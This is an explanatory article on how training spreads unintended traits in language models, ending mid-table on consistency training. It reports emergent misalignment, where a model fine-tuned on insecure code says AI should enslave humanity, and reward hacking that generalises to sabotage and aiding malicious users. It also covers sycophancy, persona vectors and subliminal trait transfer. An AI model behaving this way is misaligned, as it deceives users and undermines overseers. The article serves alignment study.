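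The result is harder to explain by reward in the condition where suggestions were right 10 per cent of the time. A guesser does best in that condition by avoiding the suggested option, since each of the other three is right 30 per cent of the time. A model that had fully learned to avoid it would score about −0.33 on the measure of deference, but the measured effect stayed near zero. Avoidance would have added only 5 percentage points to a guesser's reward, compared with 25 for copying in the 50 per cent condition, so 100 updates may have been too few to teach it.

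The features experiment has no comparison of this kind, but it tested a prediction that could have failed. The researchers measured each feature's correlation with correctness before training, and its sign generally matched the direction of the later change. This does not establish whether the features were byproducts. The prompt included four worked examples, so a model might solve its problem and then invent and solve another in the same style. It would usually get no reward, because the checker read the last answer in the text. Training would then select against continuing past the first answer, and any feature active in the invented problems would fade because it was part of a behaviour that lost reward. The researchers did not work out what the features represented, so it is unknown whether this happened.

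The equation also can't be used on its own to forecast how a trait will change. Computing the weights for an update requires the updated model, and anyone who has that model can measure the trait directly. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to cultural change, explains that the covariance may differ in the next generation, a limitation that biologists call dynamical insufficiency. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes. To forecast a whole training run, they would need further assumptions about how the model and the trait scores develop.

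### When two answers earn the same reward

The worked example assumed that an update multiplies all good answers by the same factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning need not do so. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) analyses what happens to two tokens that earn equal reward. Let p be their combined probability, A their shared advantage and d the logarithm of the odds between them. If each context has its own parameters, plain gradient training changes d at the rate

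$$\dot{d} = p\,A\,\tanh(d/2)$$

If the two tokens are equally likely, d is zero and stays zero. Otherwise, when the advantage is positive, the more likely token becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer with praise 40 per cent of the time, a correct answer without praise 20 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.6. An answer's unscaled advantage is its reward minus this average, which is +0.4 for either kind of correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. The software turns a raw score for each answer, called a logit, into a probability. A gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the answer's advantage multiplied by its current probability. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.16, +0.08 and −0.24, in the same order as above. The new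 probabilities are about 46.9, 21.7 and 31.4 per cent.

Among the correct answers, praising ones were twice as common as plain ones and are now about 2.17 times as common. Both earned the same reward, but training reinforced the praising answers more because the model gave them more often. If this continues, praise can become more common than it could in the earlier example, where its share among good answers was fixed.

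The effect depends on the training method. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* shows that a variant called the natural policy gradient leaves the odds between two equally rewarded tokens unchanged. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, the preference grows at first and later returns to its original strength. Slight preferences from pretraining could therefore become strong habits in reinforcement learning even if they are uncorrelated with reward.

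### Shared parameters

In the table experiment, every pair had its own logit, so an update on one prompt did not affect the others. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one can change its answers to others. In the deference test, the models never trained on the 512 test questions, and copying the suggestions would have earned no reward because they were all wrong. Copying became more likely on these questions because updates on other questions had changed parameters that also affected their answers.

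To see how a trait responds to such a change, let J be the training objective, written so that higher is better, and let η be the step size. A plain gradient step moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla J$$

where the gradient ∇J lists how much the objective would change per unit change in each parameter. The trait level has a gradient ∇T of its own. For a small step, the change in the trait is the sum, over all parameters, of how far each one moved multiplied by how sensitive the trait is to it:

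$$\Delta T \approx \nabla T \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla T \cdot \nabla J$$

The trait increases if this inner product is positive, decreases if it is negative, and barely changes if it is zero. Two random directions in a space of millions of parameters are almost perpendicular, so sharing parameters does not by itself make every trait drift. A trait drifts steadily only if it and the objective depend on the same parameters in a consistent way.

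This formula and the Price equation describe the same change. For a small step, the weight of an answer is approximately

$$\omega \approx 1 + \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla \log \text{Pr}(x,a)$$

and putting this into the covariance gives ∇T · Δθ again, as long as the trait depends only on the text. The Price equation starts from how much more probable each answer became, and the gradient formula traces those changes in probability back to the parameters that produced them.

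The optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a step, also affects whether a trait rises or falls. Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit improves the objective by 3 and lowers the trait by 1, and raising the second by one unit improves the objective by 1 and raises the trait by 2. The inner product of the two gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so a plain gradient step with step size 0.01 improves the objective and lowers the trait by about 0.01. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each parameter's gradient so that its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. Raising both parameters by 0.01 also improves the objective, but it raises the trait by about 0.01.

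An earlier paper by Frank, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), gives one formula for steps of all these kinds:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

Here f is the force towards improvement, which is the gradient in ordinary training, and M is a matrix that rescales it, as Adam does. The term b covers systematic pushes from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation and also applies it to natural selection. The formula implies that the objective's gradient is only one of several things that can change a trait. Part of a trait's drift might come from the optimiser's rescaling or from the random selection of training examples.

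Shared parameters can also spread a trait that is absent from the training answers. This probably explains the narcissistic-sounding answers to personality questions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found after fine-tuning on school maths. Maths solutions contain almost no narcissism, so favouring some solutions over others could hardly have made it more common. The change must have reached the personality questions through the parameters.

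### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders have a formula with the same structure, which the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended to many traits at once. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the version for two:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= V_1\beta_1 + C\beta_2 \\
R_2 &= V_2\beta_2 + C\beta_1
\end{aligned}$$

R is the change in a trait's average over one generation. Each β, called a selection gradient, is the change in fitness when one trait increases and the other stays constant. V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> measure the heritable variation in each trait, and C, the genetic covariance, measures how much the same genetic differences affect both traits.

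Suppose that V<sub>1</sub> = 2, V<sub>2</sub> = 1 and C = 0.8, and that selection favours only the first trait, with β<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and β<sub>2</sub> = 0. The first trait increases by 1.0 and the second by 0.4. The second is a byproduct, since increasing it alone would not affect fitness. If the second trait were slightly harmful, with β<sub>2</sub> = −0.2, it would still increase by 0.2, because selection on the first trait would add 0.4 and selection against the second would subtract only 0.2. A trait can therefore spread even though it reduces the fitness of those that have it.

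The gradient formula takes the same form if the objective depends on the model only through the levels of a list of traits. Let β<sub>j</sub> be the change in the objective per unit change in trait j with the other traits held constant. The chain rule then gives

$$\Delta T_i \approx \eta \sum_j (\nabla T_i \cdot \nabla T_j)\,\beta_j$$

The inner product of two traits' gradients takes the place of their genetic covariance. The term with j = i is the part of the change in trait i that comes from selection on trait i itself, and the other terms are the parts that come from its links with other traits. If flattery has a β of zero and still increases, it is wrong to explain the increase by saying that the objective rewarded flattery. If both parts are positive, the increase is partly due to reward for flattery and partly a byproduct of selection on other traits.

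The two formulas look alike, but a genetic covariance comes from differences among the members of a breeding population, while the inner products measure how the traits of a single model in training would respond to changes in its parameters.

*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* notes that biologists can derive the breeder's equation from Price's. The derivation adds assumptions that make the breeder's equation predictive, but these assumptions can fail. In *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012) warn that the equation's predictions are valid only if researchers account for all the relevant causal factors. For example, well-fed deer might have both larger antlers and more young. A biologist who did not account for food would overestimate how much antlers contribute to fitness.

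Question difficulty can mislead researchers in the same way. Easy questions tend to get short, correct answers, so short answers earn more reward on average even if length makes no difference on any given question. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so this correlation does not push the model towards shorter answers. Soubki and colleagues pooled answers to different questions when they calculated how strongly their 15 features correlated with correctness. Some of those correlations may therefore reflect differences in difficulty between questions.

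According to *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016), breeders can usually predict a few generations ahead from the genetic variation in the starting population, but once gene frequencies have changed substantially, the initial figures have essentially no predictive power. A model's gradients likewise change as its parameters change, so an inner product measured before training helps predict the effect of the first updates but may be useless after thousands.

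### Learning dynamics of fine-tuning

Research on learning dynamics studies how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied it to language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out their formula for a single step. If the model trains on an answer y to prompt x, its predictions for another prompt x′ change by

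$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x', x)\,\mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The formula applies directly to the first token of a response and needs further work to cover longer responses. G is the gap between the model's prediction for x and the output given in the training example. K is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits for the two prompts, so it measures how much a change for one prompt affects the other. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares this to mechanics, with G as the source of a force that A and K shape before it reaches its target.

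A simple form of K appears in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, for a model in which only the last layer learns. If x(h) is the list of numbers that represents a context h, then

$$K(h, h') = 1 + x(h) \cdot x(h')$$

The 1 comes from a parameter that affects every context equally. When two contexts have nothing in common, their inner product is zero but K is still 1, so strengthening a preference in one context also strengthens it in the other.

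Ren and Sutherland use the framework to explain why fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer question A falsely, with phrases or facts from its training answer to question B. On their account, training on B makes those phrases more probable for B, and some of the increase carries over to A through K. The objective rewarded the phrases only as answers to B, so their appearance in answers to A is a byproduct. They describe this explanation as hypothetical. The formula is accurate enough for small steps, but showing that it accounts for a particular false statement would require tracing that statement to the examples responsible.

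They also analyse a puzzling result of DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If DPO runs for too long, even the preferred answers become less likely. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect", which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes as lowering the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in.

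The arithmetic of pushing down a rejected response in direct preference optimisation (DPO) resembles that of two equally rewarded answers. Take four responses with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, where the second is preferred and the fourth is rejected. With a step size of 1, the part of the update that pushes the rejected response down lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises each of the others by that response's own probability, so by 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15. If only this part is applied, the probabilities become about 0.71, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.01. The preferred response loses a fifth of its probability, while the first response gains, although it was neither preferred nor rejected. A full DPO step also pushes the preferred response up, but this may not fully offset the loss. Any traits of the first response become more common as its probability rises, though no one preferred them in the data.

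Besides squeezing, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites another proposed explanation, an argument that DPO training inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. The argument is based on the average ratio between the probabilities that the trained and original models give those answers. If it is right, the decline would not depend on which responses the method pushes down.

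Results from changing the method suggest that squeezing is at least part of the cause. The same work reports that softening the downward pressure on rejected answers markedly reduced the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, traces the problem to rejected answers that already had a low probability under the model. The model has little left to learn from such pairs, but the update can keep pushing the rejected answer down, and the probability it removes from other responses goes mostly to the one that was already most likely.

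## Traits linked by earlier training

Shared parameters let fine-tuning change a behaviour that appears nowhere in the training examples, but they do not explain why training on one behaviour affects a particular other one. Often the likely reason is that earlier training linked the two. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioural coupling" for cases where fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour also brings out another. The second behaviour can be a byproduct of the fine-tuning even if the link helped the model predict text during pretraining.

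### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples discussed harming people, yet the fine-tuned model sometimes answered unrelated questions with violent advice or the view that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

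A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia reports that the effect also occurred in other advanced models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It also reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to a particular set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The 20 per cent figure applies only to that set, so it does not measure how often users would get such answers in ordinary conversation.

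Betley and colleagues trained several control models to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested, for example to teach a computer security class, did not become misaligned either. This code was as insecure as the code that had caused misalignment, so the effect must have depended on how the answer related to the request. A third control was trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests more often than this control but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on insecure code had therefore done something other than remove the model's safety training.

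In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related effect in reinforcement learning. They told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them in environments that Anthropic had used for its products, where such cheating was possible. Models that learned to raise their scores by cheating, which is called reward hacking, also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work. Most of this other misbehaviour was not rewarded in those environments, so it is better described as a byproduct of the reward hacking.

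### Warmth and sycophancy

Fine-tuning can have unwanted effects even when its examples are harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in warmer language and told it to keep the meaning and accuracy the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

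The researchers tested the models on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The difference was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 11.9 points when users expressed sadness.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the 11-point difference in accuracy when users stated a belief as greater sycophancy. But the warm models were also less accurate when users stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra deference to the user. The rest could be a general loss of accuracy. Their summary also gives increases of 10 to 30 points, larger than these averages.

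To test whether warmth was responsible, they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not by itself make models less accurate. Warm responses tended to be shorter, but adjusting for length reduced warmth's average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school maths stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

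The rewritten examples could have taught the models to agree with users if the rewriting had softened corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which makes a large change in content unlikely but could miss a small one. A further experiment avoids this problem because it involved no fine-tuning. They prompted three of the original models to be warm, and accuracy again tended to fall, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. This suggests that the models had already learned a link between warmth and error.

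Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the link between warmth and sycophancy. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so their writing may contain many examples of warmth without honesty. Or the people who rated answers in earlier training may have preferred warm answers to correct ones. If the raters are the source, sycophancy is a byproduct of the warmth training but earned reward in an earlier stage.

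### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for such links. To predict stories, speeches and forum posts, a language model has to learn how different kinds of people write and behave. The paper calls the resulting characters personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which supplies the chatbot's side of a conversation. On this account, each training example changes the model's picture of the Assistant, so a developer who wants to predict an example's effect should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

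One version of the idea treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence. For a character c, a request x and an answer y, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

where P(c) is the probability of the character before the example, and P(y | x, c) is how likely that character would be to give this answer.

Suppose the Assistant is either a conscientious programmer or a saboteur, with an initial probability of 1 per cent that it is a saboteur. A saboteur hides a flaw in half of its answers, while a conscientious programmer makes a mistake that leaves a flaw in 1 per cent of them. The probability that the Assistant is a saboteur rises to about 34 per cent after one flawed answer and about 96 per cent after two. A saboteur also tends to lie and to wish people harm, so those traits become more likely too, even though the training examples contained only code.

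Real fine-tuning is much slower than this, and in the insecure-code experiment it took thousands of examples. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates the model's picture of a character. They make the weaker claim that the Assistant's traits are a key influence on how a chatbot behaves.

The looser claim still explains some odd results. For example, fine-tuning a model to use outdated names for birds can lead it to write that the United States has 38 states. The bird names don't imply this, but a writer who used them probably lived in the nineteenth century.

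Other evidence comes from inside the network. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a personality trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, software can extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait. The model first writes some responses that show the trait and others that do not. Researchers average the network's activity over each set and subtract:

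$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait})$$

While the model writes, researchers can add αv to h, the list of numbers that represents the activity at one layer. Here v is the vector for the trait and α is a number that scales it. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors and found them for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues emphasise that prompts and fine-tuning shift a model along the same vectors. They argue that if asking a model to play a villain and training it on bad answers change the same part of its activity, training may work much like the request, by selecting a character the model can already portray.

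Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found an internal feature, which they called the "toxic persona", that was more active in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. These interventions are good evidence that the feature affects misbehaviour, and its activity on the quotations suggests that the model acquired it before the fine-tuning.

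These results do not show that the network stores a character as a single unit. Chen and colleagues broke the vector for evil into finer features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. A persona may just be a set of traits that often occur together. Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later. If so, their account will seem better supported than it is.

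### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the spread of a bad trait. Developers leave the bad answers in the training data but change the prompts so that the user asks for them. After training, they use the model with ordinary prompts. Marks and colleagues report that a model does not become broadly misaligned if the prompts in the insecure-code data ask for insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told models during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less in other ways.

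In the example of the programmer and the saboteur, both characters are likely to write flawed code when asked for it. If each would comply 90 per cent of the time, a flawed answer does not favour either, and the saboteur's probability stays at 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages acting rather than bullying.

Changing the request affected answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that the models in the original experiment learned more than how to write insecure code. If they had learned only that, the change should have had little effect on those answers. The behaviour that spread depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it, or at least on something that varied with the request.

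Two simpler explanations do not require characters. In the formula by Ren and Sutherland, the size of an update depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the model already assigns such code a high probability, so the gap is smaller and training changes the parameters less. The model may also learn to write insecure code only when a prompt asks for it.

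Both the persona account and the simpler explanation predict that inoculation will reduce the spread of misbehaviour. Only the persona account explains why the behaviour that spreads resembles a villain's, because people who secretly sabotage code are more likely to be malicious in other ways.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found an increase in Dark Triad answers that inoculation prompting did not stop. This was a weak test of the persona account, because the training material was harmless and there was no misbehaviour for the prompts to explain.

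### Creating a coupling on purpose

In all these cases, researchers had to guess which texts had linked the traits. Hahm and colleagues created new links themselves, so they knew their source. They invented three characters with two behaviours each. Ducky, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends.

For each character, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 documents describing both behaviours, in styles such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the next word in the mixture. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours. To test for the other behaviour, they asked the model ten relevant questions ten times each and had another language model judge the answers.

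Models trained on documents about a character called Ducky, then fine-tuned to explain science like a rubber duck, also began to urge users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the behaviour that fine-tuning had not targeted appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. It never appeared in models trained only on the documents or given only the later fine-tuning. Because this comparison isolates the effect of the documents, it is much better evidence that earlier training linked the traits than finding both in a finished model would be.

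Hahm and colleagues then tested whether couplings could form a chain. They added documents about a second character who shared Ducky's dislike of human friendships and also recommended whisky. No document linked whisky with rubber ducks, but after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of the relevant answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The prompting column comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers asked the model to show the first behaviour instead of training it to do so.

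| Character | First behaviour | Second behaviour | Second behaviour after prompting for the first (%) | Third behaviour after training the first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | prefers owls | prefers acacia trees | 56 | 100 |
| Quanquer | is interested in quantum mechanics | wants to conquer humanity | 47 | 71 |
| Ducky | explains science like a rubber duck | discourages human friendships | 45 | 64 |

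The couplings were fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the first behaviour in a coupled pair, such as an interest in quantum mechanics, the second behaviour appeared in 49 to 93 per cent of answers. When they fine-tuned it on an alternative, such as an interest in chemistry, the second behaviour appeared in at most 10 per cent. A developer who tested only a few kinds of fine-tuning could therefore miss a coupling.

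However, the documents explicitly linked the two behaviours rather than just mentioning them together. The researchers' instructions for the Acaciawl documents described a preference for owls and acacia trees as a marker of Acaciawl, and specified that anyone who prefers another animal prefers another tree. The model could have learned this as a rule, and that rule implies that training on eagles should not bring out a liking for acacias. In the Quanquer documents, the character studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, which gives it a reason to combine its behaviours. Ordinary text rarely states links so plainly or so often, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether models form similar links in realistic pretraining.

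The experiment supports the persona account's idea that learning about a character can determine how the effects of later training spread. But the chains do not fit a simple version of that account, in which training selects one character. Ducky talks like a rubber duck, but a different character recommends whisky, so evidence that the Assistant is Ducky should not make it recommend whisky. The model seems to have linked the behaviours themselves, so one can lead to another across characters. A defender of the persona account could reply that the model had merged the two characters into one.

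In either case, next-word prediction explains why the model learned the links, since they helped it predict the documents. The fine-tuning objective explains the rubber-duck style but not the whisky recommendation, which would not have improved the score on any of the fine-tuning examples.

Hahm and colleagues also trained the model against the second of two coupled behaviours before fine-tuning it on the first, and the second then never appeared. They had to know in advance which behaviour to suppress.

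### Behaviour that characters explain less well

Marks and colleagues list several behaviours that don't look like those of any character. Language models sometimes claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself within a few lines. Strings of apparent nonsense can make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is portraying the Assistant badly, as an author who knows little chemistry might write a chemist who makes mistakes.

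The persona account may be right to treat strange behaviour as a poor portrayal of a persona, but this makes the account harder to test. If human-like behaviour also counts as support, few observations could refute it. Gould and Lewontin criticised the same weakness in adaptationist explanations. The account is stronger when it predicts which change to the data will stop a trait from spreading, as it does with inoculation prompting.

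In another of their examples, which concerns text outside the Assistant's own lines, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the model a task it usually prefers, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, whereas the version without later training usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. Training the Assistant's answers had evidently changed the model's predictions about a coin that the Assistant did not control.

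Training might also reward a way of choosing between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which learns to switch to whichever persona holds each user's attention. No persona would need to have engagement as its own goal. The reward would explain the switching, while pretraining would explain how each persona behaved.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Characters seem to explain even less in *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any sequences that broke the formatting rules, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, called the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often, although a human reader could not tell from the numbers that they came from a model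 that preferred owls.

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer worked reliably only when the teacher and student started from the same parameters, and they proved a result that helps explain why.

Both models start with parameters θ<sub>0</sub>. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers a loss L, which measures how far the model is from preferring owls:

$$\Delta\theta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L$$

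This step also slightly changes the teacher's outputs when it writes numbers. They change by approximately JΔθ<sub>T</sub>, where the matrix J gives how much each output changes per unit change in each parameter.

The student now takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its own number outputs and the teacher's. Because it starts from the same parameters, the same matrix J describes how its outputs respond, and its step is

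$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

where η is the student's step size. The inner product of the two steps is

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Since the teacher's direction is the one that lowers L, the student's step changes its own distance from preferring owls by

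$$\nabla L \cdot \Delta\theta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \leq 0$$

For small training steps, imitating the teacher's numbers therefore cannot make the student like owls less, and it makes the student like them more if the teacher's new preference affected the numbers at all.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, its output on number prompts is 3a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Raising the teacher's b by 0.1 raises its number output by 0.1. A gradient step changes the student's parameters in proportion to their effect on the number output, so matching the teacher raises the student's a by 0.03 and b by 0.01. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by a tenth as much as the teacher's. If the student were initialised differently, its number output might be 3a − b. Matching the same change would then lower b by 0.01 and make the student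 like owls less.

In this example, increasing b helped the student imitate the numbers, so training selected for that change. The same change also made the student prefer owls, as when one gene affects two traits. The preference is still a byproduct, because answering questions about owls did nothing to reduce the training loss.

The proof covers small steps from shared parameters. It does not directly apply when the teacher gets its preference from a prompt, because a prompt does not change its parameters. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) prompted each teacher to like an animal, asked it 30,000 times to continue a sequence of random numbers, and removed continuations that named the animal or had the wrong format. They then fine-tuned students on 7,500 of the remaining examples.

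The researchers measured how likely the student was to begin its answer with the animal's name when asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Across five open models, this probability rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points after training on numbers from an unprompted teacher. The effect varied by model, with an average rise of 9.1 points in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and no rise in the smallest Qwen model. For some animals, the preference went down. Africa and Mani (2026) dropped subliminal learning from their experiments in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* because they could not produce it reliably in different models.

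Preferences can also pass from teacher to student through useful text. Yanagisawa and colleagues had the biased teachers solve school maths problems and kept only the correct solutions that did not mention the animal. Training on these solutions raised the students' probability of naming the animal by 3.3 points on average. The rise was only 0.85 points when the researchers penalised drift from the original model, most heavily at the start of training. With this penalty, the students still gained 22.2 points in maths accuracy, compared with 23.0 without it, although one of the five models gained 7.3 points less. So the models did not need the preference to improve at maths, which fits the view that the preference was a byproduct. A penalty near the end of training worked less well, probably because the students had already acquired the preference.

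### Ordinary learning and geometry

One alternative to the persona account is that all these cases are ordinary learning from data. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, a change learned for one prompt carries over more to another when the two prompts' outputs depend on the parameters in similar ways. Earlier training shapes that similarity. Training on text in which warm people avoid disagreement could lead the network to process warmth and agreement in similar ways, even if the network never represents a warm person.

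Subliminal learning is the best evidence for this view, because the training text contains no readable clue to a character. One proposed mechanism, more detailed than the general view, is token entanglement, in which making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable because the network uses some of the same parameters to produce them. Another proposal is that students may learn the preference mainly from divergence tokens, the few places in a sequence where a teacher with a different preference would have written something else.

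Yanagisawa and colleagues found that training a model on text from an unbiased teacher could shift its preferences for animals. The size of the shift was strongly related to how likely the model was to name the animal before training. Unbiased text doesn't favour any particular character, so some drift in personality can probably be explained without referring to characters.

An explanation based on ordinary learning can fit almost any result after the fact, because every trained network depends on its data and parameters. To predict a result, researchers have to measure how strongly two behaviours depend on the same parameters before training one of them. Without that measurement, this explanation predicts less than the persona account, which lets people predict a model's behaviour by guessing how a saboteur might behave.

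A second alternative concerns the geometry of the network's representations of different behaviours, or how they are arranged. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises experiments in which separate fine-tuning runs arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment. It also reports that general misbehaviour achieved a lower training loss than misbehaviour confined to the training task.

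A small calculation shows why a network trained to write insecure code might learn to be harmful in general. Suppose one parameter makes the model harmful in general and another only makes it write insecure code. Raising the first by one unit increases the tendency to write insecure code by 2, because the network already represents general harmfulness well. Raising the second by one unit increases it by 0.5. A gradient step moves each parameter in proportion to its effect, so each parameter's contribution to the increase is proportional to the square of its effect. The squares are 4 and 0.25, so the general parameter contributes about 94 per cent of the increase.

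If the general solution has a lower training loss, the fine-tuning objective partly explains why misbehaviour spreads. In that case, the quickest way to improve the measured objective was to strengthen something that also produces harmful answers elsewhere, even though wishing people harm does not itself improve an answer to a coding request.

Hahm and colleagues tested a simple version of the geometric account. Adding the vector for one of a character's behaviours to the network's activity also brought out the other. This could happen just because the two vectors pointed in partly the same direction. The researchers therefore removed the overlap. If v<sub>1</sub> is the vector for the first behaviour and v<sub>2</sub> the one for the second, they used

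$$v_1' = v_1 - \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_2 \rVert^2}\,v_2$$

which is perpendicular to v<sub>2</sub>. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 60 to 80 per cent of answers, depending on the character. These are the highest rates over many combinations of layer and strength, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Still, overlap between the two directions cannot be the whole explanation. Later layers might turn activity associated with the first behaviour into activity associated with the second, which would also be a fact about the network's internal structure but a more complicated one.

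The persona, geometric and ordinary-learning accounts can all be partly true. A network could represent a character as a direction in its activity, and ordinary updates could strengthen that direction. The accounts lead to different advice for developers. A developer would change what the training examples imply about the Assistant under the persona account, or check which internal features the examples strengthen under the geometric one. Only the ordinary-learning account gives a reason to worry about training on numbers generated by a teacher model.

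### Training models to agree with themselves

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, found that consistency training could have opposite effects on different traits. This method teaches a model to give similar answers when it tries a question several times or sees it in different forms. Developers like it because it doesn't need people to supply correct answers. Opposite effects would be unexpected if unwanted traits belonged to one bad character, because a method that weakened the character should reduce them all.

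Africa and Mani compared seven methods. In one, the model writes three answers and trains on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In another, the model drafts an answer, revises it and trains on the revision. A third, activation consistency training, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue that might bias the model, such as a user's wrong suggestion. It trains the model to have the same internal activity with the cue as without it.

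The researchers first fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults. For sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models also confirmed wrong ones. Another fault, spurious correlation, meant relying on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. The researchers then applied consistency training and measured each fault again.

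| Fault | Runs in which it decreased (%) | Average change with activation consistency training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | −17.2 |
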